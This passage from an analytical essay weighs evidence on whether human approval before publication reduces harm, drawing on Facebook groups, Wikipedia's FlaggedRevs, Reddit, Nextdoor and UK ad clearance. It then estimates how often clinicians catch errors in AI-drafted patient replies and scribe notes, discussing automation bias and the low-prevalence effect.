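Speed cameras are a closer parallel because authorities tend to put them where there have recently been many collisions. *Statistical Advice* (Maher, 2013), a review of Scotland's camera programme, cites an analysis of British sites where fatal and serious collisions had dropped by 54%. Of those 54 percentage points, 34 were regression to the mean, 10 were the general improvement in road safety, and 10 were the effect of the cameras. One remedy is to wait after choosing a site and take the "before" figure during the wait. Maher describes a study of 906 road sites that did this, with waits of at least six months. Accidents fell by 43% compared with the period that had led to the choice of sites, but by only 23% compared with the waiting period.

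A Facebook group leader dealing with a dispute won't wait six months to act. The study instead used matching, which Linden recommends for data of this kind, especially matching on the measure that might fall by itself. Two groups with the same history of reports and deletions up to the same hour should calm down on their own at about the same speed. In the matched groups, which had no approval rule, the share of posts that were reported fell by 23%, and the 17% figure already allows for that drop.

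Matching doesn't fully solve this problem, though. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Suppose the adopting groups are always quarrelsome and most other groups are peaceful. A peaceful group will match a quarrelsome one only if it is measured during a bad month. It then becomes peaceful again, whereas the quarrelsome group would have stayed quarrelsome without approval, so the comparison makes approval look less effective than it was. But if the adopting groups had just had a single outbreak of trouble, while their matches had steady trouble at the same level, the comparison makes approval look more effective than it was. Researchers may not be able to tell from the counts of reports and deletions which of these was more common, because a feud between two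 members and a wave of spam can produce the same numbers.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the effect of approval somewhat, but it is hard to see how it could account for most of the remaining fall. It would have to bring the adopting groups down from 0.75% to 0.10% while groups with nearly the same record fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%. It also brings a group back towards its usual level, not far below it. The researchers' regression also found fewer reports, and it adjusts for the fourth week before the switch, well ahead of the surge in moderation. The results don't cover the 1,426 groups without a partner, which presumably had the most unusual run-up.

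Some groups may not have chosen approval. In *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*, Alison (2021) announced on 17 March that Facebook would temporarily require leaders to approve all posts if many of their members had broken its rules or belonged to groups it had removed. If the leaders repeatedly approved posts that broke the rules, Facebook would take down the group. The change was to reach users around the world "over the coming months", which are the months of the study. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues discuss approval as something groups choose and do not mention forced adoption.

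Leaders who could lose their group have a much stronger motive to reject doubtful posts than leaders who chose to turn on post approval, so results from forced groups may not apply to voluntary ones. Facebook also announced that it would show posts from rule-breaking groups lower in members' feeds, and fewer viewers would mean fewer reports. The rise in comments per post suggests that lower placement was not the main cause of the average result, but there is no way to tell how many of the 8,767 groups had to use post approval.

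### Posts that members never submitted

Requiring approval can also discourage members from submitting posts. Groups had published 80 posts a day before the switch. By day 28, members were submitting about 58 a day, 22 fewer, and leaders held back roughly 28 of those. So a little under half of the drop in published posts came from members submitting less. This deterrence built up over four weeks, whereas filtering began with the first rejection.

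Fewer submissions do not necessarily mean better ones. If approval puts off careful and careless members equally, the share of bad posts stays the same. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave this question to future research, and evidence from wikis (websites that readers can edit) is mixed.

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) examined 136 wikis on the hosting site Wikia that stopped letting people edit without an account. In a typical wiki, edits that someone later undid fell from 44 to 10 a week (77%), while edits that survived fell from 617 to 409 (34%). Bad edits therefore fell from 6.7% to 2.4% of the total, although no one was checking edits in advance. A small obstacle can evidently discourage a larger share of bad contributions than good ones, but the wikis lost about six good edits for every bad one they avoided.

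Having to wait for approval is a different obstacle from having to create an account. Tran and colleagues found no significant change in the share of edits that other editors undid after Wikipedia editions began reviewing edits before publication, although people without accounts seem to have contributed somewhat less. If Facebook members reacted the same way, deterrence reduced the number of submissions without improving their quality, so group leaders' rejections must explain more of the fall in reports.

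Keeping a bad post out may also improve what other people write. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments by comparing cases just either side of the cut-off for intervention. When Facebook's software deleted a comment in a thread of 20 comments or fewer, people broke the rules less later in the thread, even those who hadn't written the deleted comment. Hiding the comment instead had little effect. The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that were hidden or deleted, so the result did not depend on users' willingness to report. A group leader who stops an insult before anyone reads it may also prevent angry replies, and perhaps angry posts the next day.

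Only the filtering has a clear counterpart when people approve AI drafts, since review does not deter a model and a reply to one patient does not provoke a worse reply to the next. Reports may therefore fall less than they did on Facebook. Suppose deterrence had halved the share of submitted posts that were reportable, as in the second row of the table, and leaders caught 78% of the reportable posts that remained. With equally good and equally strict reviewers but no deterrence, the share of outputs reported would drop by 65% instead of 83%.

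Reviewers of AI drafts may also be worse at catching problems than group leaders are. A group leader can usually recognize an abusive post by reading it, but a clinician may have to open the patient's chart to find a wrong dose in a fluent reply.

### A randomised follow-up without human approval

Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook study or published a detailed critique of it by late 2026. The closest study is *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024), a Reddit experiment with software that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is writing it. The software can show a message or block the post until the user fixes it, and no person has to approve the post. Reddit randomly assigned 97,616 users to write with or without the software, so regression to the mean would affect both groups equally and can't explain a difference between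 them.

Users with the software submitted 13% fewer posts, and those posts received 9.4% fewer reports in total. Because submissions fell by more than reports did, reports per submitted post rose by about 4%. Reddit's automatic filter removed a third fewer of these users' posts and comments, but human moderators removed about as many as before. Among users who submitted something, moderators removed 17.7% more from those with the software than from those without it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people used the messages to learn how to reword forbidden posts to get past the filter.

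## Wikipedia and Reddit: evidence that does not rest on reports alone

The Facebook study could not show how much of the fall in reports came from members reporting less, because nobody judged the posts independently. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so researchers can count the edits that other editors later undid, or "reverted", whether or not any reader complained. Tran and colleagues counted reverted edits in 17 language editions that began to hold some edits for approval.

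### How FlaggedRevs works

The software, FlaggedRevs ("Flagged Revisions"), sorts editors into trusted and untrusted. People without an account are always untrusted, while those with a new account become trusted once they have contributed enough, which on German Wikipedia means at least 300 edits. Trusted editors' changes appear immediately, but untrusted editors' changes wait in a queue until a volunteer reviewer approves them, reverts them, or corrects and publishes them. Until then, most readers see the last approved version of the article.

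Tran and colleagues counted edits month by month for a year before and a year after each edition turned the system on. They used an interrupted time series, a method for finding out whether a count jumps or changes direction at a known date. In simplified form, their model was

count = each edition's own trend + β₁ × on + β₂ × on × month + error

where "on" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. β₁ is the jump at the switch, and β₂ is the change in the monthly trend.

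The study had no matched group of editions without the system, so another change in the month an edition adopted it could distort that edition's result. But the 17 editions adopted the system at different times, which makes a single outside cause unlikely. Experienced editors, whose changes mostly went live as before, also serve as a rough comparison group.

### Fewer bad edits in view, but not clearly fewer bad edits

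The table shows the jump at the switch for each group of editors, in standard deviations of each edition's monthly figures.

| Editors | Reverted edits that readers could see | All reverted edits | Share of edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| Making a first edit with an account | −1.76 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Returning, with an account | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
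| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Readers saw far fewer bad edits once reviewers had to approve edits first. The falls of 1.78, 1.76 and 1.27 are the only results in the table that remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. As expected, the change was small for experienced editors.

However, contributors did not clearly make fewer bad edits. Editors without accounts had fewer edits reverted, but the result narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. They also made fewer edits overall, so the share reverted barely changed. In the researchers' simulations, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations. A smaller improvement, such as the fall of 0.33 in the share of all editors' edits that were reverted, could be real and still not reach significance.

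A fall of 1.78 standard deviations could be a large or small percentage fall. If an edition has 100 visible reverted edits in each of the twelve months before the switch and 10 in each of the twelve months after, every monthly figure is 45 away from the average of 55. The standard deviation is therefore 45, and the fall of 90 equals two standard deviations. A fall from 100 to 90 also equals two, because the standard deviation is only 5. Two is about the most that this kind of before-and-after comparison can produce. The Wikipedia result of 1.78 therefore shows that the switch mattered much more than ordinary variation between months, but it does not show what share of bad edits reviewers kept out.

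### Bad edits that nobody reverts

Part of the fall follows from the definition of a visible reverted edit, which is an edit that somebody undid after readers could see it. Suppose a wiki's editors revert 100 bad edits a month after publication and overlook another 50. If they instead revert the same 100 before publication, the number of visible reverted edits drops from 100 to zero. Readers are better off because they no longer see those 100 edits, but they still see the other 50. The number of bad edits they see has therefore fallen by two-thirds, while the number of visible reverted edits has fallen by 100%.

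The result is still some evidence that reviewers did more than click "approve". If they had let everything through, other editors would presumably have kept finding and undoing bad edits, and the visible count would have stayed high. This argument depends on editors checking approved changes as carefully as they used to check new ones, and they may be less careful if they assume the reviewer has already checked.

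Editors seem to have overlooked quite a few bad edits before the editions turned FlaggedRevs on. When they did, the system queued old edits by untrusted editors as well as new ones. Reviewers reverted many of the old edits, and the number of reverted edits by people without accounts jumped that month. Some reviewers may have applied stricter standards than before, but at least some of those old edits had probably been misleading readers without anyone noticing.

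The share of edits reverted therefore has the same weakness as a count of reports. It is roughly the share of edits that are bad multiplied by the chance that somebody notices and undoes a bad edit. Mandatory review probably raised that chance. Suppose 10% of edits were bad and editors undid 80% of them, so that 8% of all edits were reverted. If the share of bad edits then fell to 8.4% and reviewers caught 95% of them, the revert rate would still be about 8%. The revert rate could therefore have stayed flat even if what people wrote improved by that much.

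Reverts also depend on what the community thinks a reviewer should check. For *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (2024), Tran, Take and colleagues analysed 67 documents about FlaggedRevs, mostly discussions among editors, and interviewed seven people who knew the system. Editors disagreed about whether reviewers should only stop obvious vandalism or should also check facts. A Polish moderator said that some reviewers used the tool to demand higher quality while others looked only for vandalism. An English editor asked whether a reviewer who sees a shocking claim cited to a book that isn't online has to find out whether the book exists. A reviewer who doesn't check will approve a well-presented falsehood, and it may never appear in the revert count. Because these are editors' opinions, they show how such errors get through but not how often.

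### The cost of waiting for approval

Approval also delays good edits. In their 2024 study, Tran and colleagues reported that the median waiting time for pages with an edit still in the queue was two hours on German Wikipedia, 326 hours (more than 13 days) on Russian Wikipedia and 648 hours (27 days) on Ukrainian Wikipedia. The number of reviewers probably explains much of the difference between the German and Russian editions. In an earlier paper, they counted 19,994 people with review rights on the German edition and 2,422 on the Russian one.

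If a reader without an account corrects a wrong date, other readers may therefore not see the correction for two weeks. If a trusted editor updates the article in the meantime, most readers won't see that update either until a reviewer deals with the first edit. Few people will complain, because they don't know a better version exists.

Delaying good edits can do more harm than blocking vandalism prevents. Suppose untrusted editors make 1,000 edits, of which 100 are vandalism that other editors would have removed after an average of one hour, and 50 correct mistakes. Holding all 1,000 for review spares readers 100 hours of vandalism, so complaints about vandalism would fall however long the review takes. If each correction waits two hours, mistakes stay in articles for an extra 100 hours in total. If each waits 326 hours, the total is 16,300 hours. An hour of vandalism may do more damage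 than an hour of an ordinary mistake, but it would have to do 163 times as much for the slower review to prevent as much harm as it causes.

Editors of some smaller Wikipedia editions asked for a setting that shows unreviewed edits by default because they didn't have enough reviewers. This setting removes the delay before edits appear, but it also lets readers see vandalism.

Newspapers that approve readers' comments face a similar problem and can respond by accepting fewer of them. According to *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), *The New York Times* allowed comments on top stories for only eight hours on weekdays, even with software to help its moderators. Readers can't report a comment that was never written, so a shorter commenting period could reduce reports without making the remaining comments better. In a hospital, a patient who waits three days for a clinician to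 approve a reply may be harmed by the delay, but a log of complaints about AI replies won't include a reply that didn't arrive.

### Post Guidance: one trial, four rates of reporting

The Reddit trial of Post Guidance, software that checks posts while people write them, had no approval step, but it is useful here because the change in reporting depends heavily on what reports are divided by. In the 63-day trial, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues enrolled people who started to write a post in one of 33 communities and followed each of them for 28 days. They counted how many times other users reported each person's posts. The headline fall of 9.4% is in reports per enrolled user, including those who never submitted anything.

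The same results give very different answers with other denominators:

| Reports divided by | Change in the denominator | Change in the rate of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled users | none | −9% |
| Submitted posts | −13% | +4% |
| Posts that survived moderation | +6% | −14% |
| Views of posts | +27% | −28% |

Each figure in the last column is 0.906, the ratio of reports with the software to reports without it, divided by the same ratio for the denominator. For views, that is 0.906 ÷ 1.266, or about 0.72.

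The rise in reports per submitted post is the least informative of these figures. Reddit's automatic filter removes many posts, probably before many people can see and report them. It removed far fewer posts from users with Post Guidance, so more of their submissions reached readers. Reports per submission could therefore rise even if the posts were no worse.

Dividing reports by surviving posts comes closer to reflecting what readers saw. Moderators and filters removed 56.5% of submissions from users without the software and 47.3% from users with it, so users with the software had more surviving posts despite submitting fewer. The paper gives the cut-off for survival as 72 hours in one place and 24 in another, which could change the figure slightly. A more serious problem is that when readers report a post and a moderator then removes it, the reports are still counted even though the post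 is not among the surviving ones.

Reports per view best describe how often people who see a post object to it, but a few very popular posts can account for most of the views. If one harmless joke attracts a million extra views, reports per view will drop even though every other post is as bad as before. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in views runs from 3% to 56%, which corresponds to a fall in reports per view of 12% to 42%, ignoring the uncertainty about reports.

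Reports per enrolled user are the better measure of how much trouble the posts caused in total, and reports per view are the better measure of what an average reader encounters. Both fell, so the improvement does not depend on which one is used. An organisation that introduces human sign-off and publishes only its complaints per draft could mislead people even if all its figures are accurate.

### Why the fall on Reddit is easier to interpret

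Members of the Facebook groups knew or could find out that a leader had approved every post, which may have made them less likely to report. On Reddit, readers saw posts written with and without Post Guidance in the same communities, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe no label distinguishing the two. The same people, with the same reporting button and the same opinion of the moderators, were therefore judging both sets of posts.

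A reader who would report an insult in one group's post would also report it in the other's. A general loss of interest in reporting would therefore reduce reports about both groups by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. This brings b, the largest factor by which reporting could have fallen in the earlier bound on harm, much closer to 1. The 9.4% fall (confidence interval 4.1% to 14.4%) is thus much better evidence that the posts changed than an equal fall in a before-and-after comparison would be.

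The posts could still differ in how easily readers notice a problem. Post Guidance matches patterns in the text, so it can, for example, require every AskReddit title to end with a question mark. It may stop careless mistakes that readers often report, while allowing or even encouraging cleverly worded posts that break the rules in less obvious ways. More views also give each bad post more chances to be reported, so the 9.4% could understate the improvement.

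Reddit's own staff removed 9.2% fewer posts and comments from users with the software, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Volunteer moderators removed about as many from users with the software as from those without it. However, they had more posts left to judge from users with the software, so similar removal totals don't mean that the average remaining post was equally bad in both groups.

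The software worked better in some communities than in others. The ratio of reports with the software to reports without it was about 1.5 times as high in communities with more than seven rules as in those with fewer. Reports may well have risen in the communities with many rules, even though they fell overall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that more posts survived there and that some were borderline, acceptable to moderators but not to ordinary members.

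### Nextdoor: less offensive content without fewer reports

Reports can also fail to reflect a large improvement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom had a filter that hid offensive content. Software did the filtering without human approval.

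The filter in the 2022 trial hid a comment only if a member had already reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. It reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%, probably because many people had seen a comment before anyone reported it. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments for "toxicity" almost as soon as someone wrote them and hid the worst from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%. The trials differed in other ways, but the contrast shows how much harm can happen while a service waits for reports.

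The second trial also measured how many posts members reported out of those they saw. The average stayed at 0.007 per member in the group without the filter and 0.003 in the group with it, before and after the filter began. Reports therefore did not visibly change, despite the large drop in offensive posts.

One reason may be that members mostly report things that a toxicity score doesn't detect, such as scams. Reports were also so rare that the trial could easily have missed a fall. The standard deviation in the group without the filter was about 0.4, nearly sixty times the average, so a few people who reported many posts could have strongly affected the result. These people may also explain why the two groups differed before the trial started. A manager who looked only at reports would have concluded that the filter did nothing.

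### Advertisements that someone checked before broadcast

British television advertising has long used approval before broadcast. Clearcast checks the advertisements, and viewers can later complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which decides whether an advertisement broke the rules. In *Building trust in UK TV advertising*, Clearcast uses complaint figures as evidence that its checks work. It cleared 30,501 advertisements in 2022, and the ASA upheld complaints against 0.07% of them. Clearcast gives a figure of 0.02% for 2025.

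These figures are weak evidence of how many misleading advertisements got through. An advertisement counts against Clearcast only if it breaks a rule, someone complains, and the ASA formally investigates and upholds the complaint. The ASA's *2024 Complaints cases in context* reports 12,383 complaints about television advertising in 2024, grouped into 4,008 cases. Its *Consistency with Clearance Centres* reports that the ASA published 21 television rulings the following year and upheld 15. If the number of cases was similar in both years, there was about one ruling for every 190 cases. Many of the other complaints were presumably unjustified, but a low number of upheld rulings can't show that they were.

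The ASA disagreed with Clearcast most often about whether an advertisement was misleading, rather than about harm or offence. Viewers know when an advertisement has offended them, but they may never learn that a product claim was false. Complaints are therefore likely to be least complete for misleading advertisements, the problem that Clearcast's checks most often let through.

The ASA has begun to look for problems in some online advertising without waiting for complaints. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the rules) describes a trial in which software collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcohol and related products, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. Between 1% and 3% probably broke the rules, at least thirty times the share of television advertisements with an upheld complaint. Clearcast's checks may account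 for some of that gap, but much of it could exist because the online figure comes from a search for breaches, while the television figure counts formal rulings. Checking a random sample of approved television advertisements in the same way would give a much fairer comparison.

Australia's plan to stop requiring advance approval of medicine advertisements might have shown what happens to complaints when approval ends. The requirement applied until 1 July 2020, according to RAPS, a professional society that publishes regulatory news. But the medicines regulator had taken over all complaints about this advertising two years earlier, and a new advertising code took effect around the same time as that takeover. Sinclair (2020), in *Review of the Therapeutic Goods Advertising Framework*, found that having a single place to complain had made the process less confusing, which could itself increase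 complaints. The pandemic then disrupted the regulator's work just before approval was due to end. Sinclair also found that the regulator's performance measures for complaints focused mainly on how quickly it handled them, and recommended that the regulator pay more attention to outcomes for consumers.

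## How many errors human reviewers catch in AI drafts

Review does not reduce the number of mistakes a language model makes in its drafts, so how much harm approval prevents depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful drafts that reviewers correct or reject.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro, Handley and colleagues directly measured how often physicians catch errors in AI drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible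 blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty AI drafts, catching about a third, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four.

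This figure is rough because the study had so few physicians and errors. The physicians reviewed faulty drafts 80 times in total and corrected the error about 26 times. If those reviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be 23% to 43%. But some physicians read more carefully than others. If each physician caught either every error or none, the study would have only 20 independent observations, and the interval would be 16% to 54%. Six or seven physicians would then have caught all four errors, but only one did, so the narrower interval is probably closer to the truth.

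Neither interval accounts for the choice of errors, and a different set of four might have been much easier or harder to spot. Physicians may also have read less carefully than they would in practice because no real patient could be harmed, or more carefully because researchers would look at their work.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message and left the error in it. A hospital that counts edited drafts as corrected will therefore overestimate its catch rate. Asking the reviewers doesn't help much either, because a physician who has overlooked an error has no reason to think the draft was unsafe. After the exercise, 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

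In the invented service with 200 harmful drafts a month, reviewers with a catch rate of one third would let about 133 through. If recipients still reported 10% of those, reports would fall from 20 a month to about 13. Reports would fall to 3.2 a month only if recipients reported just 2.4% of the harmful drafts that got through.

### Errors in clinical notes, before and after signing

A clinician who checks an ambient scribe's note took part in the conversation it describes, which gives her an advantage over a clinician who checks a drafted reply to a message. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found accidental omissions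 in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

These errors were in the drafts, and the study did not measure how many remained in the signed notes. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error. About 40 signed notes would still contain one if physicians caught 90% of those errors, and about 270 would if they caught a third. The estimate of 400 is probably too low, because the physicians who had to approve the drafts also rated them, so any error they missed is missing from the ratings too.

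*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners by Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), has the same problem. Of the 141 GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. A GP who corrects little may have an accurate scribe, or she may read quickly and miss its mistakes.

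Independent checks find many errors, but the number depends heavily on what counts as one. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models then checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts, and two of them tried to refute each suspected error. Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. The share fell to 24.8% without counting invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. In a sample of the notes, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the review standard.

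A catch rate also depends on which errors are counted. A clinician who corrects every wrong dose but ignores trivial slips has a high catch rate if only dangerous errors count and a low one if all errors count.

Fox and colleagues found that two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none was possible. The clinician who made the call can recognise the mistake if she reads that part of the note, but a colleague who opens the note a year later will probably assume that the examination took place.

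For this reason, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should keep tracking errors after clinicians sign the notes. Other clinicians copy signed notes into later notes and referrals, and other AI tools summarise them, so one wrong dose can end up in several documents. Sorin and Klang also argue that omissions are hard for clinicians to detect because nothing in the note shows what is missing. If a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. The article is a short commentary and doesn't measure how often errors spread or omissions go undetected.

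Reviewers miss visible errors as well as omissions, though omissions may well be harder to spot. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, no more than seven of the 20 physicians corrected the misspelled medicine name, and five noticed that the reply about the sick child did not mention ketoacidosis. That difference is too small to show which kind of error is harder to spot.

Clinicians correct some errors before they sign. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Style changes were much rarer (7.2%). These figures cover only what clinicians changed, so they don't show how many errors clinicians missed. Taylor N. Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University,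 told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that there was no current research on the edited notes that go into patients' charts.

### A review process that caught most errors

An older study of dictated notes shows how researchers could fill this gap, and that human review can work well. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers compared all three versions with the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care.

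| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 468 | 138 (64%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (15%) |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 17 (8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of the rest. Together they removed 96%.

The transcriptionists had much better conditions than most people who approve AI drafts. Correcting text was their job, and they worked from the physician's dictation. The drafts averaged 38 errors each, so they plainly needed correcting. Many of the errors were obvious nonsense, as when the software transcribed "follow up in 3 to 5 d" as "neck veins are evaluated". The 91% may be slightly too high, because the people who prepared the reference transcripts used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide and may have copied some of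 their mistakes.

The physicians' part of the process is a better guide to human sign-off because the text they received was much closer to the AI drafts clinicians see. It was readable, and only about one note in seven had a significant error. The physicians reduced errors by 49%, from 41 to 21, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 64% if the errors were independent. That interval overlaps with the estimate from Biro and colleagues. The 49% is a net figure, so the physicians may have caught slightly more errors and introduced a few of their own.

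Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Two people each marked errors in the same subset of 33 notes for Zhou and colleagues. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also leave most draft replies unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists overall usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% from three other live trials.

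A harmful draft that nobody uses counts as caught because it can't hurt a patient. If clinicians picked 19.4% of drafts at random and sent them unchanged, their catch rate would be 80.6% even though nobody had looked for errors. The New York system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, so many drafts went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Comparing the drafts that clinicians use with those they ignore is more informative. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford Health Care. The model found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they didn't use (0.69 per draft). If clinicians had chosen at random, the drafts they used would have contained about 86 errors,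 so they avoided about 58% of those through their choices. They could still correct the other 36 before sending the replies.

The true figure may be lower. In a validation sample of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57, while the model found errors in only 36. If the model tends to miss the same subtle errors as busy clinicians, the used drafts will seem to have fewer errors than they do.

Clinicians seem to have been better at avoiding some errors than others. Incomplete answers, details from the wrong patient's chart and wrong names were less common in the drafts they used. Failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care and departures from clinical guidelines were slightly more common, but these differences are about one percentage point, so one or two errors could account for them. If the pattern is real, it resembles the earlier example in which reviewers mostly caught glaring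 errors and complaints fell by more than harm did.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

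Reviewing a written draft is a different task, but here too the reviewer sees the machine's answer before working out her own. A confident, well-written draft might strengthen the bias, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by a language model and others by physicians. They made over 20% fewer edits to the model's summaries. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions equal in overall quality. The versions that began as AI drafts were more complete but contained more false statements, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of the false statements were minor. Starting from an AI draft may therefore reduce omissions in the final text but increase false statements.

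Checking also takes time, and saving time is the main reason for using the drafts. About two-thirds of the scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues saw at least 26 patients a day. A GP who saw 26 patients and spent two minutes checking each note would spend 52 minutes a day on checking. In one of the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Biro and colleagues suggest that fatigue and workload contributed to the misses in their experiment, but all of their participants had the same 18 messages, so we can't tell from the results how much.

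### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for if it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This "low-prevalence effect" also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

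One likely cause is that people's attention drifts when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested this on 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one worked, which was mixing in short runs with many targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms. An organisation can't count on extra reviewers either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who classify images of blood cells, points out that the effect pushes everyone's judgement in the same direction, so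 combining several opinions doesn't cancel it out.

These experiments used images, and the effect could be stronger or weaker when someone checks a reply to a patient against a chart. If it is similar, the catch rate in everyday use may be lower than the one third that Biro and colleagues found. Four of their 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, whereas the UC Davis physicians found potentially serious errors in only 5.3% of notes.

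The catch rate may also fall as models improve. Suppose a new model halves the share of harmful drafts from 2% to 1%, but reviewers become less attentive and catch 20% of them instead of 60%. Harmful drafts that get past review make up 0.8% of all drafts both before (2% × 0.4) and after (1% × 0.8), so the lower catch rate cancels out the model's improvement.

That example is pessimistic. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 35 of the 500 targets in a thousand images when targets were common, and about 3 of 10 when they were rare. They missed a larger share of the rare targets but far fewer in total. A better model will usually lead to fewer harmful outputs even if reviewers pay less attention, but the gain will be smaller than tests of the model alone would suggest.

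It isn't certain that people check less when a system becomes more reliable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they depend on it more, but by less than the improvement would justify. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which greater reliability made no overall difference to how often people rejected wrong advice, but made them reject it less often in the condition where the system showed the most of its reasoning.

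### What an approval rate can show

Reviewers who read carefully may still approve nearly every draft unchanged. If only 2% of drafts are harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful draft and leaves the rest alone will approve 98%. A manager who can't observe the catch rate and looks at the approval rate instead may wrongly suspect that nobody is reading.

Let A be the share of drafts that reviewers approve unchanged, and let r be the share of harmless drafts that they edit or reject anyway. With h for the share of drafts that are harmful, and assuming that reviewers who miss an error leave the whole draft alone,

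A = (1 − h)·(1 − r) + h·(1 − s)

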